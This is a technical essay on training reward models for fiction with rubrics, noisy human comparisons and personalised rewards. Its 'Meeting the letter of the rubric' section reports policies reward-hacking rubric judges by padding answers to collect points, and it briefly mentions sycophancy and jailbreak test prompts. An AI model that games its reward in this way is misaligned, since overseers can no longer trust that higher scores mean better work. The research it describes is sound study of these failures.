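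The sets of stories were so unequal that experts could have agreed this much without agreeing about individual stories, so these figures may be less promising for training a model on literary quality than they look. Suppose each answer depended only on chance and on where the story came from, so that every New Yorker story had a 92% chance of passing the question about the ending and every GPT-3.5 story had an 8% chance. Two experts would then agree only by luck on which of two GPT-3.5 stories ended better. The average kappa, calculated from the published pass rates, would still be about 0.40, almost exactly what the study found.

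On a few questions, the experts agreed more than differences between the sources would explain. The question about original ideas had a kappa of 0.66, of which those differences would account for about 0.43. Overall, the study is good evidence that experts can distinguish professional stories from AI stories written in 2023, but weak evidence that they would agree when comparing two stories from the same model, which is the comparison RLHF usually needs.

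Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the test also favours a certain kind of fiction. They say it reflects a narrow group of experts with a background in "highbrow" literary fiction and may carry Western biases. A story could lose credit on perspectives for having a single viewpoint, or on form for working within a traditional one, however cleverly. The human stories in the trial came from the same magazine as the example the experts used to refine their measures, which could only help those stories. A good bedtime story about a bear might fail several questions because it has a familiar form and little hidden meaning.

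### Whether the AI judges agreed

Sun writes that both the human experts and the language models in this study reached high levels of consensus. She concludes that a language model may not yet be able to write a good story but can already evaluate one.

The paper reports the opposite about the models. The researchers gave the 14 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, told them to list relevant elements of the story before answering, and compared their answers with the majority verdict of the three experts. The average kappa was 0.016 for GPT-3.5, 0.035 for GPT-4 and −0.006 for Claude, so the models matched the experts about as well as random answers would. The best result on any question was 0.31, for GPT-4 on clichés. Sun also overstates the experts' consensus. She says the judges agreed on fuzzy qualities such as believability and characterisation, but those two questions had kappas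 of only 0.33 and 0.31.

All three models are more than three years old, so the study cannot show how well current models judge fiction. Sun has separate evidence for her view. She built an editor by giving Claude her own criteria, and found it as good as many human editors. But that is one writer's experience with nonfiction, using criteria that suit her own taste. A model could be useful in this way without being able to rank strangers' stories as a panel of experts would.

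AI judges may also favour AI prose. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) reports that language models preferred their own writing to the work of Nobel Prize winners. If a judge has this bias, it can easily affect the answer to a question as broad as "Is the use of metaphor sophisticated?"

### Why standards move

People often discover what they want by looking at outputs, which makes it hard to keep a standard fixed. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for the outputs of language models. The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading led them to add new criteria and reinterpret the ones they had. The researchers call this criteria drift. They argue that some criteria depend on the particular outputs people have seen, so nobody could write them all in advance.

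Several experts in the Torrance study also noticed that the AI stories kept repeating the same words, such as "tendrils" and "inky darkness". A reader might accept "inky darkness" once, but after the fourth story it is a cliché, and the same sentence now fails a question it would have passed an hour earlier. For the bear prompt, a rater might find that the seal gives the bear a shell in 20 out of 30 stories, which no sensible editor would have thought to ban beforehand.

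When the criteria change partway through a project, early and late scores are no longer comparable, which defeats the purpose of having a standard. But refusing all changes means ignoring what the raters have learned. A reasonable compromise is to let the rubric change freely during a pilot, freeze it for the main collection, and give any later revision a version number. The developer can also set aside 30 stories and have raters rescore them under each new version. If the stories' average score drops from 6.0 to 5.4, the new version is probably stricter.

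A good story may also break a sensible rule. Even the New Yorker stories did not have a 100% pass rate on any of the 14 questions, and 39% of the answers about their characters were "no". Chakrabarty and colleagues mention plays in the tradition of Bertolt Brecht, which deliberately deny the audience a satisfying ending. For this reason they treat the questions as additive, so a story can fail one and still be judged good. A rubric can allow for exceptions by including a line such as "breaks a convention to good effect", although raters will agree less about that line than about most of the others.

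### Hume and the search for qualified judges

Sun's reply about philistines works only if we can tell who they are. Hume tried to explain how in "Of the Standard of Taste", his defence of expert judges. He accepted that beauty is a response in the reader and not a property of the work.

Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* to show how one response to art can still be better than another. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a cask. One says that it is good except for a slight taste of leather, and the other says the same but tastes iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom. The two men had finer palates than the people who laughed, and Hume held that critics can likewise have a finer perception of art.

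The best-known objection is that this is circular. If good works are the ones that qualified judges approve of, and we recognise qualified judges by their approval of good works, we can't identify either. A developer would be reasoning circularly if they hired editors for disliking the ornate story and then cited the editors' verdict as proof that the story is bad.

In an influential 1967 defence of Hume, the philosopher Peter Kivy argued that we can recognise some of a judge's qualifications without first knowing which works are good. In Hume's example, the key in the cask shows who has the finer palate, whatever anyone thinks of the wine. A developer can set a similar test by changing the seal's eyes from brown to grey halfway through a story and seeing which raters notice. Hume also wanted judges to be free from prejudice, which the developer can test by checking whether a rater's verdict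 changes when the author's name does.

This removes only part of the circularity. Hume wanted his critics to have compared different kinds and degrees of excellence, and we need some idea of excellence to know whether they have. Fine perception also doesn't settle what to value. The relatives proved that they could detect leather, but they didn't prove that leather spoils wine. Similarly, an editor and a parent may both notice every ornament in the bear story, and the parent may enjoy them.

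Hume accepted that no standard can settle some differences in taste, which he traced to people's temperaments and to the customs of their time and country. He thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. He also relied on the test of time, noting that Homer still pleased readers after two thousand years, but nobody can apply that test to a story a model has just written. His argument therefore gives more support to asking perceptive and practised readers which features of a story matter than to letting them decide how many points each feature is worth.

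### Rubrics as rewards

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers began to use rubrics directly as rewards. An AI judge reads the policy's response, decides which criteria it meets, and adds up the points. This replaces a reward model trained on people's comparisons, so people influence the reward mainly through the criteria, and an AI model often writes those too.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual calculation. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something desirable and negative for a fault. Then

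reward = (weights of the desirable features present + sizes of the weights of the faults avoided) / (sum of the sizes of all the weights)

The reward always lies between 0 and 1. In the bear rubric, "no description holds up the action" is equivalent to a fault with a weight of −3. The plain story's reward is 9/14, or 0.64, and the ornate story's is 6/14, or 0.43. Training on that rubric would make the model more likely to write plain stories.

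*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu et al., 2026) applies the approach to open-ended writing. It uses the language model Qwen3-32B to write a separate rubric for each of 19,000 writing requests. The model first proposes 15 to 20 qualities that might matter for the request. It then selects and merges these into five to eight criteria, because a quality that appears twice under different names would count twice in the reward. Finally, it describes what a response must do to reach each level on each criterion. The levels must differ in something observable, such as whether the evidence in an argument supports the conclusion or is only relevant to it.

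The same model scores the responses. The reward is the sum of a response's scores divided by the highest possible sum, so a story with scores of 8, 6 and 7 out of 10 would get a reward of 21/30, or 0.70. The policy also receives the rubric before it writes. For new requests, a smaller model supplies the rubric, so users don't have to.

Training raised scores on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests where another AI model grades the responses. A policy with 4 billion parameters improved from 0.681 to 0.863, and one with 8 billion improved from 0.713 to 0.871. The smaller policy's score for literature and art rose from 0.64 to 0.84. Four human experts scored its writing at 0.708 after training, up from 0.546.

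Reinforcement learning contributed only part of the improvement. The researchers first trained the policy to imitate the best of five responses from Qwen3-32B, as judged by the rubric. This raised the smaller policy's score to 0.816, and reinforcement learning added the last 0.047. How the rubrics were constructed made a larger difference. When Qwen3-32B wrote each rubric in a single step, the fully trained policy reached only 0.766.

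Seeing the criteria may also have raised scores by itself. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a larger model that the researchers did not train, scored 0.796 when it answered directly and 0.864 after revising its responses with feedback based on the generated rubrics. Such feedback can therefore raise a model's score without making the model more capable.

The human experts also scored the writing as improved, but they used the same criteria and scoring scale as the AI judges, so their scores show only that the writing met those criteria better. Zhao and colleagues do not report which version the experts would rather have read. In other fields, people asked which version they preferred have chosen the one that scored lower.

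### Meeting the letter of the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies to answer questions in medicine and science, and used a separate panel of three stronger AI models from different companies to check whether higher rewards meant better answers.

The researchers first looked for criteria that the training judge wrongly marked as met. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, these errors became more common during training. Early in the medical run, all three panel members rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria, by weight, and that share later rose to 65%. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

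The judge made three main types of mistake. In 36% of them, it gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. A story might get all 4 points for the first line of the bear rubric, for example, even though the bear never goes home. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response only implied or left out, such as a friendship that the story never shows. In 29%, it accepted a loose match, which would be like accepting any sea animal in place of a seal. Developers can reduce the first type by splitting compound criteria, so that going to the beach, befriending the seal and returning home each earn points separately.

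A stronger judge cannot correct a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of models compare the original model's medical answers with those of the policy trained under the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but the same models preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without one. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

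The researchers suggest that the policy had learned to include whatever might earn points. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics they analysed rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded the absence of faults. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could become bloated or misleading. The explanation rests on correlations, since the researchers did not retrain a policy with more weight on faults. A panel of AI models also made all the judgements, though it agreed with human graders on individual criteria about as well as human graders agree with each other.

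The percentages may differ for fiction, but rubrics for stories seem open to the same problem. Nearly all of the 14 Torrance questions are about whether a story has some good quality, and only the one about clichés is directly about avoiding a fault. The New Yorker stories passed about 12 of them. A policy rewarded on the total would score higher by passing all 14, so it might give every bear story a surprising turn, several perspectives, a hidden meaning and an unusual form. Professional writers leave some of these out, and the study didn't test whether a higher total still means a better story when a model is trained to maximise it.

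Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its responses to one fixed list. It also measures how often the training judge marks a criterion as met when a stronger judge does not. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, while trying to preserve what the original rubric was meant to require. This makes criteria drift deliberate, but rewards from different stages of training may no longer be comparable.

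Randomly dropping criteria doesn't supply missing ones, and revising the criteria helps only if a person or model identifies what is missing. A developer training a policy on the bear rubric should regularly show people who haven't seen the rubric stories from before training and the latest ones, and ask which they would rather read to a child. If rewards keep rising while readers increasingly choose the older stories, the developer should stop training and read the policy's recent stories.

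## Fitting a reward model to unreliable judgements

Even when raters follow a rubric, the reward model is usually trained only on which of two stories they chose. The recorded choice looks the same whether the rater clicked the wrong button, mistook rare words for skill, or likes ornate prose. Simple arithmetic shows how each of these affects the fitted scores differently.

### Random slips shrink the gaps

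Suppose a share p of raters truly prefers the plain bear story to the ornate one, and chance flips a share ε of all labels. The plain story keeps the votes of supporters whose labels survive and gains the votes of opponents whose labels flip:

observed share = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If p is 80% and ε is 25%, the observed share is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an 80% share gives the plain story a score lead of log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, while a 65% share gives it a lead of log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, which is less than half as large.

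The order survives because the same formula can be written as

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Flipping each preference label at random with probability ε multiplies the expected margin by which the labels favor one response over another by 1 − 2ε. The preferred response therefore keeps a positive margin as long as ε is below one half. At exactly one half, the expected margin is zero for every pair.

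Flipped labels shrink large score gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a 60% preference becomes 55% and its gap halves, from 0.41 to 0.20. A 99% preference becomes 74.5%, and its gap falls from 4.6 to 1.07. Even a unanimous preference shows up as 75%, so direct votes on a pair can't indicate a gap above 1.10. The reward model will therefore tend to understate how much worse a terrible story is than a mediocre one.

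If each vote is also randomly flipped with probability ε, identifying the winner of a close pair takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many votes. That is 4 times as many when ε is 25% and 25 times as many when it is 40%.

A developer who knows ε can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a corrected loss for DPO, the method that trains a policy directly on comparisons:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss as labelled − ε × loss if reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

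Averaged over many labels, this loss equals the one that unflipped labels would have produced. But as ε approaches 50%, the denominator approaches zero, which magnifies random variation in the data. The guide estimates that ε lies between 5% and 20% in most real datasets. For stories, developers have no clean labels to count the flips against, so any value of ε is partly a guess.

### Flipping labels on purpose

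Shen and colleagues flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. They report that performance was unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were wrong.

With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Calling them "unaffected" overstates their robustness, because random guessing already gets half the pairs right. A reward model that drops from 70% accuracy to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses 35% of its lead over guessing.

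Accuracy changed little because it only measures whether the preferred response gets the higher score, and random flips mostly preserve that order. The models' confidence changed much more, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50% as the researchers flipped more labels. On the UltraFeedback dataset, flipping 30% of labels made an overconfident model less confident, which cut its calibration error (the typical difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) from 0.183 to 0.086. A lower calibration error isn't necessarily an improvement, since a useless model that always predicts the average would have none.

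In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the test on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has about 160,000 training pairs of chatbot responses. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would miss most of the change. The gap halved at about 16% flipped labels for a model with 86 million parameters, and at about 33% for one with 2 billion. The formula above predicts 25% for a close pair.

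The flips also made the smaller model rely more on length. The correlation between response length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. When Wu flipped half the labels, leaving no information about which response was better, the model's ranking still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length. A model with little else to learn from may end up favouring long answers, even though noise in the labels does not itself favour them.

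Wu also found that it mattered which labels were flipped. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Wu reversed all of the close pairs, which is more like what raters would do if they shared a preference for the worse of two similar responses. Raters who couldn't decide would guess, and would reverse only about half of them. The result is therefore less worrying for stories than it looks, even though competent stories are often close in quality.

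Other recent tests suggest that reward models tolerate randomly flipped labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.843 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, when trained without added corruption and 0.804 when trained with 25% random corruption. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that its scaling trend persisted when noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The researchers suspect that the trend takes more comparisons to become clear when labels are noisy.

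### A bias that more data confirms

Now suppose the raters all respond to ornament as well as quality:

perceived score = quality + b × ornament

Suppose the plain story has a quality of 2 and no ornament, while the ornate story has a quality of 1.5 and an ornament of 1. If b, the weight raters give to ornament, is 1, they choose as if the scores were 2 and 2.5, so 62% pick the ornate story. Without the bias, only 38% would. With 100 votes, the plain story still has about a 0.5% chance of getting more votes by luck, and with 10,000 it has practically none. As votes accumulate, the gap between the fitted scores converges to 0.5 in favor of the worse story.

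*ABC-Align* (2026) describes a simulation for comparing bias with noise. Each response has 20 features, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. A biased labeller adds a fixed set of extra weights to the true ones. If the extra weights are as large overall as the true weights and unrelated to them, geometry shows that the labeller picks the wrong response in 25% of pairs.

A labeller who used the true weights but flipped a quarter of the labels at random would be wrong as often as the biased labeller. With enough data, a reward model could recover the true ranking from the randomly flipped labels, but a model trained on the biased labels would learn the biased weights and still get 25% of pairs wrong, however much data it had. The label-flipping experiments therefore offer little reassurance to a developer whose raters share a preference for ornate answers.

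Errors that depend on the content of the responses have also done more damage in experiments. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) flipped preference labels with a probability that depended on features such as length, and the accuracy of existing training methods fell sharply as the flips increased. A new method that estimates how likely each label is to be wrong did better. Its estimates closely matched the true flip probabilities, but the researchers could check this only because they had created the flips themselves, whereas with real stories nobody knows which votes for the ornate version are errors.

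Some shared errors matter more than others. *Beyond Binary Preferences* found almost no loss in accuracy when the researchers shifted ratings along the scale. But in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), simulated raters who consistently scored too high or too low did more harm than raters who scored erratically. The results probably differ because the models in the second study had to predict the ratings themselves. If everyone scores two points too high, the predicted ratings will be too high but the order of the responses need not change, whereas a shared taste for ornate writing changes the order too.

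Raters can share a bias because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress or distressing material may change which responses raters reward. They do not test this hypothesis.

Correlated errors also make a large sample less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.1, then 100 votes on a pair contain about as much information as 9 independent votes, and adding more votes could never provide more information than 10 independent ones.

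A reward model can exaggerate a mild bias in its training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models relied too heavily on surface features that the labels favoured only modestly. Penalising such a feature to correct the bias can discard real information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which two methods of removing length bias both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people had preferred the longer response. The paper argues more broadly that correcting one bias pushes training towards others. For example, a penalty on rare words might remove a showy phrase like "bruised-pearl sky" along with an apt description of a seal, and the policy might then earn its reward with sentimental endings.

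In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show how to check for this problem before training the policy. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They prove that a small amount of training will increase sycophancy if, among the starting model's outputs, responses that agree with the user have a higher average reward than responses that correct the user. A developer could have the starting model write many bear stories and compare the average rewards of the ornate and plain ones. A higher average for the ornate stories predicts that training will increase ornament, but someone still has to decide whether readers would welcome it.

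### Opposite tastes and the Borda count

Raters can also disagree without making any errors. Suppose A is the ornate bear story, B is the plain one, and C is another plain story with a weaker ending. Lovers of ornament make up 55% of the raters and rank the stories A, B, C. The other 45% dislike ornament and rank them B, C, A. This table gives the share of raters who prefer the story in each row to the story in each column:

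| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ornate) | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B (plain) | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C (plain, weaker ending) | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

A beats both of the other stories by majority vote, but B has the highest vote total, and a reward model fitted to these votes gives B the highest score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when developers pool comparisons from people who disagree, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by their average share of the votes against the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs sampled equally often, and a model that can give each output any score.

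In this example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. These scores imply that 63% of raters prefer the plain story (B) to the ornate one (A), but only 45% do. The unanimous votes for B over C raise B's score, and the model uses that same score when comparing B with A.

The winner therefore depends on which other stories the developer includes. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have won by 0.20. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, reverses the result. A developer who generated many weaker variations of the plain story could lower the ornate story's rank without changing any rater's preferences.

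Raters can also gain by lying. If the raters who love ornament claimed to prefer C to B, the totals would become 1.10 for A, 0.90 for B and 1.00 for C, and their favourite, A, would win. Most paid raters probably have no reason to do this, but users who want a chatbot to suit them might.

B may still be the better choice. Everyone ranks it first or second, and if the 55% like both A and B while the 45% strongly dislike A, readers would be happier on average with B. If the 55% much prefer A and the others find it only slightly worse than B, A would be better. The votes are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from such comparisons alone.

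In a hypothetical example from the research, a chatbot advises students applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. A reward model trained on the users' comparisons would discourage the chatbot from mentioning the grant, although the information would greatly help the students who need it and barely inconvenience the rest.

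Pooling comparisons recovers the ranking by average satisfaction under certain conditions, mainly that people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every output. Ornate stories may well break this condition, because readers who find a plain story acceptable may love or hate an ornate one.

With three raters, the disagreement can disappear from the scores entirely. If their rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each story is preferred by ⅔ of the raters in one comparison and ⅓ in the other, for a total of 1, so the fit gives all three stories the same score. Three raters choosing at random, without any preference, would produce the same scores on average. Although each of these raters has a clear favourite, the reward model does not steer the policy towards any of the three stories.

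A different voting rule would also have drawbacks. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for combining individual rankings can satisfy all of a few basic fairness criteria. Developers can choose which compromise to make, but if they simply use the usual loss function, they accept its compromise by default.

### Whether to drop contested pairs

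Developers often try to clean their data by keeping only the pairs on which raters agree. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with summaries of Reddit posts. From an existing dataset, they made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, a set with a spread of agreement levels similar to the original data, and a random selection. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

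The model trained on the spread of agreement levels was the most accurate on 1,267 other comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The researchers also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The rank correlations for the best version of each model were:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
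| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The researchers then used each reward model to train a small summarising policy, and measured how much its summaries shared wording with reference summaries. The reward model trained on a spread of agreement levels again gave the best results. The policy trained with the high-agreement reward model didn't improve on two of the three overlap measures.

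Gooding and Mansoor explain that people usually agree when one summary is obviously better, perhaps because the other is ungrammatical. A reward model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial signs of quality and get few examples of finer distinctions. This is plausible, but the table only partly supports it. The high-agreement model matched the experts best on factual consistency, which is not a superficial quality, and overlap with a reference summary is itself a surface measure. They also note that their random set closely resembled the spread set. Yet the models trained on these two sets had correlations of 0.69 and 0.35 for consistency, so some of the other differences may be due to chance too.

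The study still gives developers a reason not to keep only the easy pairs, but it offers less support for training mainly on contested ones, because training on low-agreement data gave the worst results almost everywhere.

More recent work on general chatbot data favours moderate cleaning. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) tested removing 10% to 40% of pairs and got the best results at 20–30%, roughly the known amount of noise in datasets such as HH-RLHF. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models together to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse. People who checked the results agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. With a single older reward model as the filter, they agreed with only 69% and 57%. Developers therefore need to check a filter's decisions against human judgements before using it to reverse labels.

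Cleaning the data by dropping contested pairs is riskier for stories, because raters can split for very different reasons. They may split over two equally dull stories, or over one that half of them love. In the example with 55% and 45%, dropping the contested pairs would remove every comparison that involved the ornate story, A. The developer would keep the unanimous verdict that B is better than C, and the reward model would have to estimate A's score from its resemblance to other stories. Before dropping a contested pair, a developer can show it to the same raters again. If they repeat their choices, the split is probably a difference in taste and worth keeping.

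### Giving some raters more weight

A developer can give more weight to votes from more accurate raters instead of dropping pairs. If each comparison has one correct answer for all raters and they err independently, the best weight for a rater with error rate ε is log((1 − ε)/ε). A rater who is wrong 10% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is wrong 30% of the time gets 0.85, and one who guesses at random gets 0.

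Estimating ε is difficult. If 60 of 100 readers love ornament and a program treats the majority as correct, it will classify the other 40 as bad judges of ornate stories. Giving those 40 less weight then makes the majority's taste appear nearly unanimous. A safer estimate uses each rater's consistency on repeated pairs and accuracy on pairs with an obvious winner. However, Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering by consistency can change the labels, so the developer should also check which opinions end up with fewer votes.

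Raters who explain their choices well may not deserve more weight, because people can give reasons for choices they didn't make. Wu asked 50 people to compare chatbot responses and then explain some of their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice. People didn't point out the switch in 91% of these 200 cases, and in 42 cases their explanation drew on the content of the rejected response.

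Wu treats this as evidence that the preferences behind RLHF are unstable. But people had already made their choices before the switch, so the experiment is better evidence about their explanations than about the labels. A rater may have composed a good explanation of why the ornate story is better only after choosing it, so the explanation is weak evidence that the choice was careful.

### Predicting a range of scores

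A reward model can also represent disagreement directly. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, the model predicts a range of possible scores for each output. One version predicts an average μ and a standard deviation s, so that

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters will choose A. If A divides readers and its standard deviation is 2, the prediction falls to 69%. An ordinary reward model could express that drop only by moving the two scores closer together.

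Another version assigns a probability to each of several possible scores, and it can reproduce the votes for all three bear stories. Suppose B always scores 2, C always scores 1, and A scores 3 with a probability of 55% and 0 otherwise. These scores match every number in the table of votes, and A's average is 1.65, below B's. If A's high score were 5 instead of 3, the votes would be the same, but its average would be 2.75, above B's. The model can therefore record that A divides readers, but how much its admirers like it can't be determined from comparisons alone.

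Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs by how helpful the responses were and others by how harmless. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the responses and how much from hidden differences between judgements. In the version that predicts an average and a standard deviation, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the mixed data. The method had detected that the labels followed two standards, without information about which pairs used which.

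The researchers then tried using the predicted range to score responses. They collected jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary model trained on the mixed data did so 25.1% of the time. The two distributional models did worse when the researchers used average scores, at 30.5% and 32.1%. When the researchers scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range, the rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4%. With this scoring, the distributional models' accuracy on helpfulness was 66.4% and 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

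This kind of caution makes sense when a low score might mean that an answer is dangerous. With stories, the same caution would penalise anything that some readers dislike, however much others love it, and the policy would probably learn to write inoffensive stories. A developer could instead use the predicted range to find stories that divide readers, and have someone read them before deciding what to reward.

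Careless clicks, undecided readers and opposite tastes can all widen the range of scores a reward model predicts, so a wide range doesn't show why raters disagree. Some models also use a range to represent uncertainty from too little data. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, built a reward model with several outputs, each giving an average and a standard deviation, and trained the policy partly on the lowest reward estimates. In a toy example with eight prompts and eight responses, they showed that a reward model can have errors even when the annotator is perfect, because the comparisons don't cover every case. More comparisons would reduce that uncertainty, but wouldn't resolve disagreements caused by different tastes.

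### Separate rewards for different readers

If readers want different things, a developer can fit more than one reward. In the example with a 55% and 45% split, each group has a consistent ranking, so a separate reward for each would reproduce its preferences. A developer could also fit a separate reward for each of the three raters whose votes formed a cycle.

Splitting the data makes each reward less precise. If a developer divides 10,000 comparisons equally among five groups, each reward is fitted to only 2,000, and its sampling error is a little over twice as large. Fitting one reward per person would be even less precise, since few people will compare thousands of stories.

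Personalised models therefore share most of what they learn. *PALATE* (2026), a project on retouching portraits to suit different people, reviews several approaches. Some start with a general score and add a personal correction. Others build everyone's reward from the same few components:

reward for reader u = w_u1 × component 1 + w_u2 × component 2 + …

One component might measure vivid description and another pace. A parent with a tired child could have weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and a poet the reverse. The developer can learn the components from everybody's comparisons, and then needs only a few comparisons from each new reader to estimate that reader's weights. But the components limit what the model can represent, so if none of them captures humour, no weights will satisfy a reader who mainly wants to laugh. *PALATE* makes a related criticism, that most of these models adjust to individuals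 without explicitly learning what groups of people with similar tastes have in common.

Measured gains from personalisation can be small. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) trained a model to predict which images each person would prefer. It correctly predicted the preferred image in 66.3% of pairs, compared with 64.3% for *HPSv3*, which gives every person the same prediction. The rank correlation with individual ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.45.

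A larger improvement may be possible. Under the assumptions used earlier for the art ratings from Hayashi and colleagues, a perfect model of one person's stable taste would correlate about 0.75 with that person's ratings (the square root of 0.57, the correlation between repeated ratings). The average rating from an unlimited number of people would correlate 0.49 with them. The two studies used different images and measures, but together they suggest that individual taste exists and is hard to learn from a few ratings.

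A model can score well on a test of personal preferences without having learned them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that general reward models chose the response that suited a particular user 70–75% of the time without any information about that user, because people's individual criteria often overlapped with qualities almost everyone values, such as clear structure. To measure what personalisation adds, a developer should compare each reader's model with a general one and with another reader's model. If one reader's model predicts another reader's choices as well as that reader's own model does, it has probably learned general quality rather than personal taste.

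Fitting separate rewards also requires knowing who made each comparison, which many datasets omit. Giving each rater a fixed anonymous code is enough. To use the rewards, the chatbot has to learn something about each new reader, for instance by showing a parent two short openings and asking which one their child would like.

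## Testing a reward model on questions of taste

A developer who has fitted a reward model to comparisons of bear stories can test it on pairs it hasn't seen. The usual measure is accuracy, and guessing scores 50%. No model can reach 100% if people disagree, because one prediction can't match two raters who chose different stories. To judge whether 65% is a good result, the developer needs to know the ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach on those labels.

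### The highest possible accuracy

Suppose a share p of raters prefers the more popular story in a pair, so p is at least ½. A perfect model always picks the more popular story, so it matches a randomly chosen rater with probability p. Two randomly chosen raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², because they can both pick the more popular story or both pick the other one.

The two quantities are easier to compare in terms of the margin m = 2p − 1, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. For each pair of stories,

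best possible accuracy = (1 + m) / 2

agreement between two raters = (1 + m²) / 2

Over a whole test, an agreement rate of a means that m² averages 2a − 1. The average of m could still take a range of values. It can't be lower than the average of m², because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. It can't be higher than the square root of that average either, because the variance of m can't be negative. So

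a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If two raters agree 73% of the time, the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if raters are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, where even a perfect model can only guess. It is 84% if all the pairs are equally hard, with 84% of raters preferring the same story in each pair.

| Agreement between two raters | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
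|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 66% |
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

Narrowing the range takes at least four raters, because with two options the agreement rate already determines how often three raters will all agree. At 73% agreement, four raters would split two against two on about 20% of pairs if the test mixed clear pairs with coin flips, but on only 11% if all the pairs were equally hard.

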